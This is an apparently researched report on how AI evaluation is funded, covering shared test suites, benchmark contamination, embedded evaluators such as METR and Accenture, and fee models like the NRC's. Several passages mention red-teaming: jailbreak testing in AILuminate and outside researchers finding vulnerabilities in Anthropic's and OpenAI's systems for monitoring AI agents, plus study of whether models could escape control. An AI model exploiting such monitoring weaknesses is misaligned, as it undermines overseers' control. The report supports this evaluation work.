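The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs many of its own tests on Inspect, software it released in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use or change it for free. More than 240 people have since contributed to it. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the evaluator Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". UK AISI was still releasing new versions in September 2026, according to the package page for its *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). The institute needed such software anyway, so giving it away probably cost little extra, and outside users send back bug reports and improvements.

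Inspect Evals, a separate collection, now offers more than 200 tests to run on Inspect. The institute launched it in November 2024 with Canada's Vector Institute and the non-profit Arcadia Impact, and paid Arcadia to maintain it from January 2025.

In the autumn of 2025 that money ran short. According to *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact's appeal to donors, Arcadia had asked for enough to employ the equivalent of three full-time staff but got £53,000 for three months, enough for 1.2. Arcadia was left with about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer bug reports and proposed changes promptly. Some tests crashed, and others gave wrong results without warning, because of coding errors or changes in software they relied on. Users who didn't trust the tests checked them separately, repeating work that a shared collection is supposed to save.

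Arcadia asked for another $50,000 to get through the three months. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from his grantmaking budget, and the AI researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over. With the extra money, the collection would have cost about £90,000 for three months, or £360,000 a year. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project would cover that for 15 years. The collection's users included British and American government institutes, but Arcadia's appeal mentions regular payments only from the British one.

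*inspect-evals 0.30.0* lists Generality Labs, a London non-profit, as its current maintainer. Generality Labs accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance and asks everyone else to report problems instead. Reviewing even donated code costs money. Some work on Inspect itself also depends on short-term donations. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a developer asks for another $10,000 to cover the next month.

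### AILuminate

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium backed by several dozen technology companies. It mainly measures how fast computers run AI models. When it launched its safety test suite, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that employees of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm had helped create it. Chip makers have some reason to help, since customers who trust AI models will probably buy more chips.

AILuminate sends a model prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, and a group of other AI models judges the answers. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* says the grade depends on how often the model breaks the rules compared with the best small open models. MLCommons shares practice prompts so that developers can improve their systems, but grades the systems on hidden prompts. No tested model gets advance access to the hidden prompts or the judging models, according to insideHPC's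 *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025).

The consortium has had to keep adding to the suite, with French in February 2025 and, since then, a draft version that uses jailbreaks. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades under ordinary use, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that every model tested did worse under attack. MLCommons has partners in Singapore and India. In *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, it asks for money and for volunteers to join its working groups, though companies that give neither can still read the published grades.

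### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether AI models could help someone with difficult laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* confirms that the AI Safety Fund supported the test, but doesn't give the amount.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team recruited virologists by email and at a conference. Sixty-eight of them submitted more than 500 questions based on their own experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions.

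Since then, the money has come from several sources. Open Philanthropy gave $37,000 in March 2025 to measure how well groups of experts did on the test (Open Philanthropy, *AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025). *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio received a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, further grants from the Frontier Model Forum, a US government contract, and licences that let several developers use its tests. The European Commission has also hired a group that includes SecureBio for three years, partly to build the virology test into the Commission's own assessments. The AI Safety Fund could therefore support the original work without promising to maintain it.

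### How a test suite wears out

A published test suite often loses value as people use it, which a public good is not supposed to do. Its questions can end up in the text that developers collect from the web to train models, and a model that has seen the answers may score well without having the skill being tested. Developers can also train on similar questions to raise their models' scores. Either way, one developer can make the suite less useful to everyone who relies on its scores.

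Test suites also become too easy. SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, lasted about 18 months before models outscored people. By mid-2026 the suite that UK AISI used to measure hacking skills had become too easy for two models, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The same two models had looked similar on several older tests because both scored close to the maximum, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Newer tests showed that one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks.

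Models can still score higher on the virology test, but human scores no longer help much in comparing two strong models. Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their expertise, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52 percent on the whole test in April 2026, ahead of every expert who had taken it. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and it isn't clear who should settle those.

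Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put both kinds of wear into one formula. The useful information from a question is

importance × match between its difficulty and the models' ability × (1 − exposure)

The match is best when the strongest models get the question right only some of the time. Exposure runs from 0, for a question nobody has trained on, to 1, for one that has become completely predictable. A suite's validity is the sum over all its questions, and the random error in a score is inversely proportional to that sum, so losing half the validity doubles the error.

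Keeping test questions secret makes models less likely to have trained on them, but it also turns the suite into a club good and requires someone to guard it. SecureBio keeps some questions to itself and compares models' scores on these with their scores on questions it has shared. A model that does much better on the shared ones may have trained on them. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests to help detect leaks, forbids developers to train on the tests, and reports only overall scores. Its newer biology tests aren't public, so outsiders have to trust that it writes good questions and marks the answers fairly.

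Models improve even when test questions are kept secret, so the guardian still has to replace questions that have become too easy. Evaluation software such as Inspect lasts longer because training a model on it doesn't spoil it. The Inspect Evals failures show that it still needs regular repairs, though.

### Raising money for upkeep

A threshold fund is better suited to building a test suite than to maintaining it. Suppose the five developers have built their $50m suite, and it needs $10m a year to stay useful. Each year of maintenance is worth $4m to each developer, or $20m in total, and would cost each of them $2m if they split it equally.

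If the upkeep fund spends whatever it receives, a developer that keeps its $2m loses only $800,000 of value, so it is better off not paying. With a $10m threshold, below which the fund spends nothing, the developer would lose the full $4m. But as with the original suite, the threat to spend nothing is hard to believe, because $8m could still replace four-fifths of the worn-out questions. The fund would also have to repeat the threat every year. If it carried out the threat, the staff might leave, and refunding the contributors would not bring the staff back.

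The developers could instead raise money for the build and five years of upkeep together. The total would be $100m, or $20m each, for something worth $40m to each of them. This keeps the same ratio of value to cost as the original build, and every developer's share is needed to reach the target. The fund would then have to spend the money over time, under a contract that stops contributors from taking it back. The money might still run out early, since harder questions are likely to cost more as models improve.

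Sponsors also seem to like funding new things. In 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outsiders to create tests that would help the whole field. It said demand was "outpacing the supply", according to Tarantola's *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. Arcadia had to rely on small donors when it asked for money to fix bugs. Long contracts, such as SecureBio's with the European Commission, suit upkeep better because they pay for people over several years.

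### What expert judgement costs

Esposito and Zhang expect upkeep to get more expensive as models improve, because fewer people will be able to write good questions. Someone who knows medicine well may still not know where AI models fail, or how to write a question with a defensible answer. Hiring many ordinary experts would mostly produce more questions that models can already answer.

Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI models, and covers more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these professionals earned about 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50 percent for those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine work. After allowing for field, credentials and experience, Esposito and Zhang found that the premium was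 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

This supports the claim that difficult evaluation work costs more, but it doesn't show what a test suite costs or that the price will keep rising faster. Any leading developer could afford a 50 percent premium. The tasks also included work on training models, and the data comes from a single company that makes money by supplying experts.

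The forecast also assumes that people will continue to write the hardest questions. Models already outperform the virologists who took SecureBio's test, so they may be able to help write its successor, though using a developer's own model would be awkward. Some tests also need no expert to mark them, such as those that check whether an AI system can break into a simulated computer network, although engineers still have to build the network.

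### The case for public institutes

Even if expert labour stays affordable, free riding would still limit spending on tests. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a private producer keeps a fraction, α, of the suite's value to society and stops spending once

α × the value of a little more validity = its cost

If five developers benefit equally, each one's share of the total benefit, α, is one-fifth, and it is smaller if the public also benefits. Companies are also poor providers because, if scores affect sales or regulation, a company gains by steering the suite towards tasks its own models do well on, and it gains more as that effect grows.

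Esposito and Zhang therefore want governments to create or expand evaluation institutes, modelled on bodies that maintain measurement standards, such as Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Taxpayers would fund the institutes, and the law would protect them from the companies whose models they test. The institutes would pay top experts to keep renewing a pool of secret questions. They would publish how they choose those experts, who governs the institute, how they check for leaks and when they retire old questions. A company that used test scores to show it was obeying the law would have to disclose how old the test suite was and whether anyone had checked it for leaks.

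Taxes would solve the free-riding problem among developers, which is probably the strongest argument for the proposal. But the proposal has no budget, and government money can be unreliable too. UK AISI already does much of what Esposito and Zhang recommend, and its tight budget was one reason Inspect Evals ran short of money. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, describes the British, American and EU bodies as small teams that rely on outside expertise to carry out their basic duties. It made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help fill such gaps. For now, public institutes may be more useful as steady customers of groups like SecureBio than by writing every test themselves.

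### Simulating a market for test scores

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to examine whether keeping test questions secret would make scores more trustworthy. The simulation included six developers, 51 groups of customers, one evaluator, a regulator, the media and four types of funder. It ran for 40 rounds, each representing a month, and introduced 13 test suites over that period.

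Each developer's model had six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and safety. Each suite weighted these abilities differently, and the weights only partly matched what customers needed. Developers saw their scores, guessed what the suites rewarded and invested accordingly. In one version every decision followed simple rules, while in another language models acted as the developers, the regulator and the funders.

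Dave and colleagues compared five arrangements, from fully public test suites to fully private ones. Their main outcome was the gap between a model's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs were closest to what the suite measured. Moving from fully public to fully private suites narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 suites and widened it on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on those three in all ten runs with language models. With simple rules, it narrowed on nine suites.

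Secrecy could backfire because the private questions measured something slightly different from the public ones. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.5 on medical knowledge. A public medical test that weights knowledge at 65 percent and reasoning at 35 percent gives it a score of 0.605. A private version that weights them equally gives it 0.65, although the model is no better at medicine. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and made only the reporting private, secrecy no longer had a consistent effect.

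This result depends heavily on how the simulation represents secrecy. It treats leaked questions, training aimed at the test and deliberately different private questions as a single change in weights. In the version with simple rules, at least 93 percent of the change in the result came directly from the new weights, and hardly any came from developers changing their investments. The simulation therefore can't show how much accuracy a real suite would gain by preventing leaks, but it gives funders a reason to pay for checks that secret questions measure the same things as the public ones.

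In a much smaller test, developers could pay the evaluator for extra attempts and early access to new suites. The average gap widened by 0.011 and 0.008 in two runs with language models. The market became less concentrated in those runs but tended to become more concentrated in 30 runs with simple rules, so the wider effects remain unclear. Dave and colleagues suggest studying what happens when a developer sponsors a suite and learns how it works before its rivals do, but they haven't simulated that. They also didn't model consortia like MLCommons or competition between evaluators.

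### One shared suite or several private ones

If all the money goes into one test suite and everyone uses it, everyone misses the same problems, because no suite covers everything. Developers also have a single target to train for. Arguments about free-riding don't account for these drawbacks. Dave and colleagues conclude that no suite is neutral, since the choice of tests affects which models look good.

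Suppose a $50m suite would find 70 percent of a model's serious faults, while a $25m suite would find 50 percent. Two $25m suites with independent results would together find 75 percent, because each would catch half of what the other missed. If both found the same faults, the total would be only 50 percent. Splitting the money helps only if the suites are different enough, and competing companies may well copy one another's methods or all test whatever customers ask about.

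Extra test suites can reveal differences between models, as the newer hacking tests did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But a single organisation can find different weaknesses without competitors if it has the money to build several tests. For example, GPT-5.5 had the highest score SecureBio had recorded on its virology test, while three earlier OpenAI models did better than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test of very rare biological knowledge, on the questions they agreed to answer.

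Private suites also have drawbacks that the 75 percent figure doesn't include. Two companies may both pay to solve the same engineering problems, and neither has to publish what it finds. A developer that can choose between suites may publicise only its best result. Esposito and Zhang argue that companies are already spending heavily on overlapping private tests because the shared ones are inadequate.

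Evaluators could reduce the duplication by sharing software while keeping their questions separate. Several already do this to some extent. SecureBio runs its tests of AI agents on Inspect, Apollo builds its new tests on it, and METR, another evaluator, has built its own platform on top of it. If each group had written this software from scratch, it would have had less money for finding faults.

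## Who pays the evaluators of AI developers

Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, or see how its developer decides to release it, unless the developer gives them access. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators see much more than before, which raised the question of who should pay the evaluators.

Free riding matters less for evaluations of individual developers than for a shared test suite. An evaluation mostly benefits the public and the developer being evaluated, which can show the results to customers and regulators. Its rivals gain little, except perhaps better testing methods. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to pay for its own evaluation, but an evaluator that needs the money has an incentive not to upset the developer.

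### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed with a similar pledge on 12 September.

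Six days later Anthropic named Accenture, a large consultancy, as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" in such work over five years. That minimum, spent evenly, would come to $400m a year between them. This is an expectation rather than a commitment, though, and the money is for building capacity in general, so some of it may not go on evaluating Anthropic.

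The same announcement concedes that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pool or from governments, but will pay for the work directly because neither source exists yet. Anthropic, which has the largest known evaluation contract, therefore agrees with its critics about how such contracts should be funded.

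In October Anthropic let in a team from METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could escape their developers' control. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six people received company equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the publication terms. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the removed information.

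Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Its conditions for independence are that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating" or depend on it financially or operationally.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but thought the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hoped they were a first step rather than a retreat.

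### What the evaluators asked for

On the day of the Accenture announcement, a group of twelve research organisations published its own terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want every leading developer to bring in evaluators, on at least these conditions:

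- **Independence.** Developers do not own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and never make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator controls what it writes and discloses conflicts of interest.
- **Variety.** Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company.
- **Openness.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Developers may remove only narrow kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit.
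- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from hostile lawsuits, and funding they can count on even after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

Many signatories run or work for evaluators, so they would benefit from secure funding and wide access. The letter is still a useful standard, partly because it is stricter than Anthropic's conditions on one important point. Anthropic objects to an evaluator that depends on the developer, while the Forum objects to any other significant business between them.

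That difference matters for Accenture. Its annual revenue is over $60bn, so even Anthropic's whole $1bn, received in equal yearly payments, would make up only about a third of 1 percent of its revenue each year. It could lose the contract without much trouble. But Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, and it earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. A finding that Claude is unsafe could embarrass Accenture in front of clients to whom it had recommended Claude. On its face, the arrangement fails the Forum's test, whatever the evaluation contract says. Whether it also fails Anthropic's test depends on how hard it would be for Accenture to switch to another company's tools.

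### METR's money

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and money from pooled charitable funds. Some of its funding comes from governments, through the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

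Donations have been plentiful recently. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71m in commitments over six months, more than the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project combined have raised since 2023. But Anthropic's share of the Accenture plan would average at least $200m a year, nearly three times METR's six-month total.

Developers support METR in kind, with access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for model use. METR uses these for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that stopped supplying them would disrupt more than METR's work on that developer. METR could use donated money to replace some of the tokens, since anyone can pay to use a public model, but only the developer can provide access to a model it has not released.

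METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. METR refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. For staff conflicts, it uses a thought experiment, which the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes in his criticism of the evaluators. Staff list every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment and how each person contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

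The policy relies on METR to imagine that outsider fairly. It also leaves a gap, because its ban on donations, as METR describes it, covers people who work for AI companies but not people who have invested in them. Chen suspected that the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, was heavily exposed to AI. A ban on donors with any such exposure would be hard to apply, since Anthropic is now a public company and any foundation with a broad share portfolio may own some of it.

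### A web of donors, staff and investors

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members do not meet their own first condition. He mapped the connections between AI companies, charities and evaluators, and repeatedly found the same pattern: wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help to start evaluators, and staff move between all three. Many of the charities are associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

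One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the standards organisation Guidelight. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds now support METR. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was previously its chief operating officer and a founding adviser to the evaluator Transluce. Both men signed the Forum's letter.

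Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would trust the evaluator just because the oil money reached it through a charity. He expects the reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs, but thinks it misses the point. His concern is more with the structure, and whether the public can reasonably trust it, than with anyone's motives.

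The map is good evidence that evaluators come from a small and closely connected community, but much weaker evidence that their findings are biased. Bak-Coleman gives no example of a report that an evaluator softened. It is also unclear which way a bias would run, since an investor in Anthropic would gain from reassuring results, while a donor worried that AI might cause a catastrophe may be more interested in alarming ones. Funders may have more influence over which questions evaluators ask. METR studies whether developers might lose control of their systems, and donors with other worries might have paid for more work on discrimination or fraud. The Forum's condition about variety would help, provided the evaluators don't all have the same donors.

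Gyges makes a narrower case against relying on METR to check Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated someone they were auditing. He also considers METR too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

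More donations could solve the staffing problem, and METR could solve some of the others by moving offices and choosing carefully who works on which company. But Anthropic would still decide whether METR stays. A bank cannot make its supervisors leave, so Amodei's comparison with banking does not hold on this point.

### How far disclosure answers the critics

The evaluators do not appear to have replied to Bak-Coleman directly. Their existing answer is mostly disclosure. METR publishes its donors, its use of free tokens and its staff's social ties, which is how Gyges knew about them. Readers can use these disclosures to discount a report, but can't work out from them how much to discount it.

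A better answer may be to publish enough evidence that readers don't have to trust the evaluator. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking only for herself, argued along these lines in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), two months before Bak-Coleman's post. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make structured claims about safety that an outsider could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules, but an AI evaluator often has to use its own judgement. Weaker rules make it easier for a payer's influence to go unnoticed, even by the evaluator. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

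Anthropic gives evaluators deep access so that they can see things it won't publish. Readers can't check claims about those things against published evidence, so they have to trust someone's account of them.

Unwelcome findings evidently don't always end an evaluator's relationship with a developer. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published a report, and seven months later Anthropic gave it more access. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI signed its agreement with METR the following month. However, the companies had let outsiders look for these faults and could repair them, and METR has not yet had to tell a developer that its most profitable model is too dangerous to sell.

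### Four possible payers

| Who pays | Independence from the developer | Stability | Known cost | Which developers it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer under test | Weakest, since it can choose and replace the evaluator | Good while both sides are happy | At least $1bn each from Anthropic and Accenture over five years, if they spend what they expect | Those that volunteer |
| Donors | No direct payment, but some donors may have investments in AI | Depends on donors' wealth and interests | About $71m in commitments to METR in six months | Those that grant access |
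| An industry pool | Depends on who assigns the evaluators | Depends on whether members can leave | No pool exists yet | Its members |
| The state | Strong, though politicians may interfere | Depends on public budgets | Taxpayers' money, or fees | Potentially all, if the law requires access |

Direct payment is the quickest to arrange, because it needs the agreement of only two organisations. It is also the easiest for a reluctant developer to avoid or keep small. The Forum's letter links to supportive posts by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and by Elon Musk, but these posts don't oblige anyone to sign a contract.

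Donors can pay for criticism that no developer would commission, but a fall in AI companies' share prices could cut many donors' gifts at once. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient". METR has raised $71m, which suggests that a well-known evaluator can now raise a lot of money, though a new one would probably find it harder.

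A state can pay for evaluations without needing anything from the developer, and can send inspectors the company has no right to refuse. But its independence isn't guaranteed either. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made US federal agencies less expert and more open to partisan pressure. A government may also want its own country's developers to beat foreign rivals, or be one of their customers. A middle course is for the state to pay outside specialists to do the evaluations, as with European and British funding for METR and SecureBio.

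### Too little money, or too much influence

People who call for better funding of evaluators often have two complaints in mind: that nobody pays for enough evaluation, and that whoever pays can influence the result. Anthropic's contract with Accenture provides plenty of money but leaves the developer in control of the evaluator's position. A small donor-funded group may have no financial reason to give anyone a favorable evaluation, but it may also have too few people to find much.

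Suppose each of the five developers needs $10m of evaluation a year, and five equal-sized evaluators do the work. One evaluator writes a damning report on developer A, which can respond in any way the rules allow. The table shows the result for the following year, assuming that evaluators share any cut in the pool's income equally.

| Arrangement | What A can do | Money left for evaluation | Income lost by A's evaluator |
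|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer pays its own evaluator $10m | Hire a different evaluator | $50m | $10m |
| Pool of $50m, and developers choose their evaluators | Choose a different evaluator | $50m | $10m |
| Pool of $50m, and a neutral body assigns evaluators | Withdraw its $10m | $40m | $2m |
| The same, but no developer can withdraw | Nothing | $50m | $0 |
| The same, but each developer pays only $5m | Nothing | $25m | $0 |

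The first two rows are the same for the evaluator. If A can still choose its evaluator, sending the money through a pool changes only who makes the payment. In the last row, by contrast, evaluators gain nothing by going easy on developers, but they provide only half the evaluation the developers need.

An evaluator can have a financial reason to avoid harsh reports even if it isn't certain to lose work over them. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing a $10m contract by 30 percentage points, its expected cost is $3m in the first year alone. An honest evaluator might accept that cost several times, but over the years the evaluators that avoid it will tend to have more money and staff.

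Neutral assignment without a binding contribution helps less than the $2m in the third row suggests. The individual evaluator loses little, but the pool loses $10m, so the pool's managers now have the incentive to avoid harsh reports that the evaluator had before. They could assign A to a gentler evaluator or narrow the scope of the evaluation.

### Designing a pool that developers cannot steer

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum would help start the fund by bringing its founding members together and supplying the first money. This would probably be the fastest way to set up the fund, since the Forum already collects fees from the companies that would pay into it. But the fund would need rules to keep it from ending up under a board of developers' representatives,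 as the AI Safety Fund did.

In a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh call for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and fund them from industry fees. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to audits, so developers could not choose their own. But the fees would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked its audit could stop paying unless the rules prevented it.

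Long notice periods would weaken that threat. If any member that leaves must pay for three more years, leaving costs $30m whenever the bad report arrives. Paying for five years in advance, or $50m in the example, would protect evaluators less as renewal approached. A developer that left after a bad report in the second year would forfeit the $30m for the remaining three, but by the fifth year it would have nothing left to forfeit, and evaluators might become more cautious.

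Companies may be less willing to join a pool they can't easily leave, which is the participation problem that Dixit and Olson described. A developer that expects to do badly has the most reason to stay out and also most needs evaluating. A legal duty to commission audits would remove the option of staying out.

Assigning evaluators to developers also has drawbacks. Few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, and random selection from all accredited auditors might send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's cybersecurity. The clearinghouse could select only from those with the right expertise, but if just two or three qualify, a developer will soon know which evaluators to win over. The clearinghouse must also prevent evaluators from selling other services to the companies they assess. Even if funding were perfectly neutral, Accenture would still have a potential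 conflict of interest because it uses Claude.

Even an evaluator with guaranteed money and no other business can do little without inside access. A developer that can't cut the budget could still take back company laptops, delay access to a new model or stop supplying free tokens. The funding agreement would have to fix the terms of access for as long as the funding lasts, and let the evaluator tell the public if the developer broke them.

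## Making AI developers pay: fees, audit duties and insurance

Developers can leave a voluntary pool or never join it. Legislators can take away that choice by charging every developer a fee, the compulsion Olson described, or by requiring developers to buy audits or insurance. Either approach ends free riding among the companies the law covers, though they then argue about how much each should pay. Companies the law doesn't cover can still free ride.

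### A fee that raises $50m a year

Suppose shared testing and research costs $50m a year and is worth $100m a year to the five unequal developers from the earlier example: $40m to A, $30m to B, $15m to C, $10m to D and $5m to E. Their yearly AI revenues are $40bn, $30bn, $15bn, $10bn and $5bn. A government charges each of them

its revenue ÷ the revenue of all covered developers × $50m

which works out at 0.05 percent of revenue. E can no longer hold out for a better deal, and nobody gains by waiting for A and B to pay. The table shows this case and two ways it could go wrong.

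| Developer | Fee with all five covered | Fee if B is outside the law | Fee if the law counts all of B's $300bn group revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20m | $28.6m | $5.4m |
| B | $15m | $0 | $40.5m |
| C | $7.5m | $10.7m | $2.0m |
| D | $5m | $7.1m | $1.4m |
| E | $2.5m | $3.6m | $0.7m |

If B avoids paying, the other four still gain overall, but A pays $8.6m more while B uses the results for free. If the law fixed the rate at 0.05 percent instead of fixing the total, the other four would avoid this increase and the fund would have $35m.

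If the fee applied to sales inside the country, B couldn't avoid it by moving abroad. It would have to stop selling there, and few companies would abandon a market to save 0.05 percent of what they earn in it. But a developer that gives its models away would pay nothing, because it has no sales.

The last column shows why developers would fight over which revenue the fee covers. If B belongs to a group that earns most of its money from other businesses, a fee on the whole group's revenue costs B $10.5m more than it gets back. B would therefore lobby for a fee on AI revenue alone, and A would lobby against it because the broader definition saves A $14.6m. A fee on AI revenue alone would also require someone to decide how much of a search engine's income comes from AI.

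A government could instead charge developers for the computing power they use in training. A fee of $1m per 10²⁶ calculations would raise $50m a year if developers together performed 5 × 10²⁷ calculations. The fee would apply to companies that train large models before they have much revenue. But income would vary with the timing of large training runs, and companies would have a new reason to understate the size of those runs.

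A compulsory fee also removes a useful check on the quality of the research. Contributors to a voluntary fund can stop paying if its research is poor, but developers that owe a fee have to persuade the government to spend the money better.

### How American reactor owners pay for their regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from activities that Congress has excluded. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the budget at $971.5m and the exclusions at $152.6m. After small billing adjustments, the agency must collect about $818.8m.

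It first charges for work that benefits a particular company, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant, at $337 per staff hour. Yearly fees on licence holders cover the rest. For operating reactors, the calculation is

(reactor budget − service charges + small adjustments) ÷ number of reactors

($682.4m − $158.6m + $3.8m) ÷ 95 ≈ $5.55m each

This would suit AI fairly well. A public evaluator could bill a developer by the hour for testing its new model, and divide the cost of common test suites and software among all developers. The yearly nuclear fees already pay for some shared research, including work on cracking in reactor materials, cybersecurity and computer codes for simulating reactors. Taxpayers cover $19.2m of regulatory groundwork for advanced reactors, so the owners of existing plants don't have to pay for work that helps new competitors.

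The NRC sets the total it will collect before dividing it among reactors, so each reactor's fee depends on how many others there are. The Palisades plant in Michigan rejoined the operating reactors in time for the 2026 calculation, which saved each of the other 94 about $59,000. A closure would raise the fee for the reactors that remain.

Fee funding has not prevented staff losses at the agency. Its 2026 budget funds about 121 fewer people working directly on its main tasks than the year before, mainly because of a federal resignation scheme and other voluntary departures. The fee per reactor still rose by 4 percent. Part of the increase pays for construction work tied to an office relocation, which reactor owners can't decline to fund.

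Politicians can also change the fee rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to enforce deadlines for its decisions by setting fixed caps on its service fees. The caps will make costs more predictable for applicants. But since yearly fees recover whatever service fees don't, a review that exceeds its cap could raise other licence holders' yearly fees, unless Congress excludes the extra cost from fee recovery.

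### How drug companies pay for faster reviews

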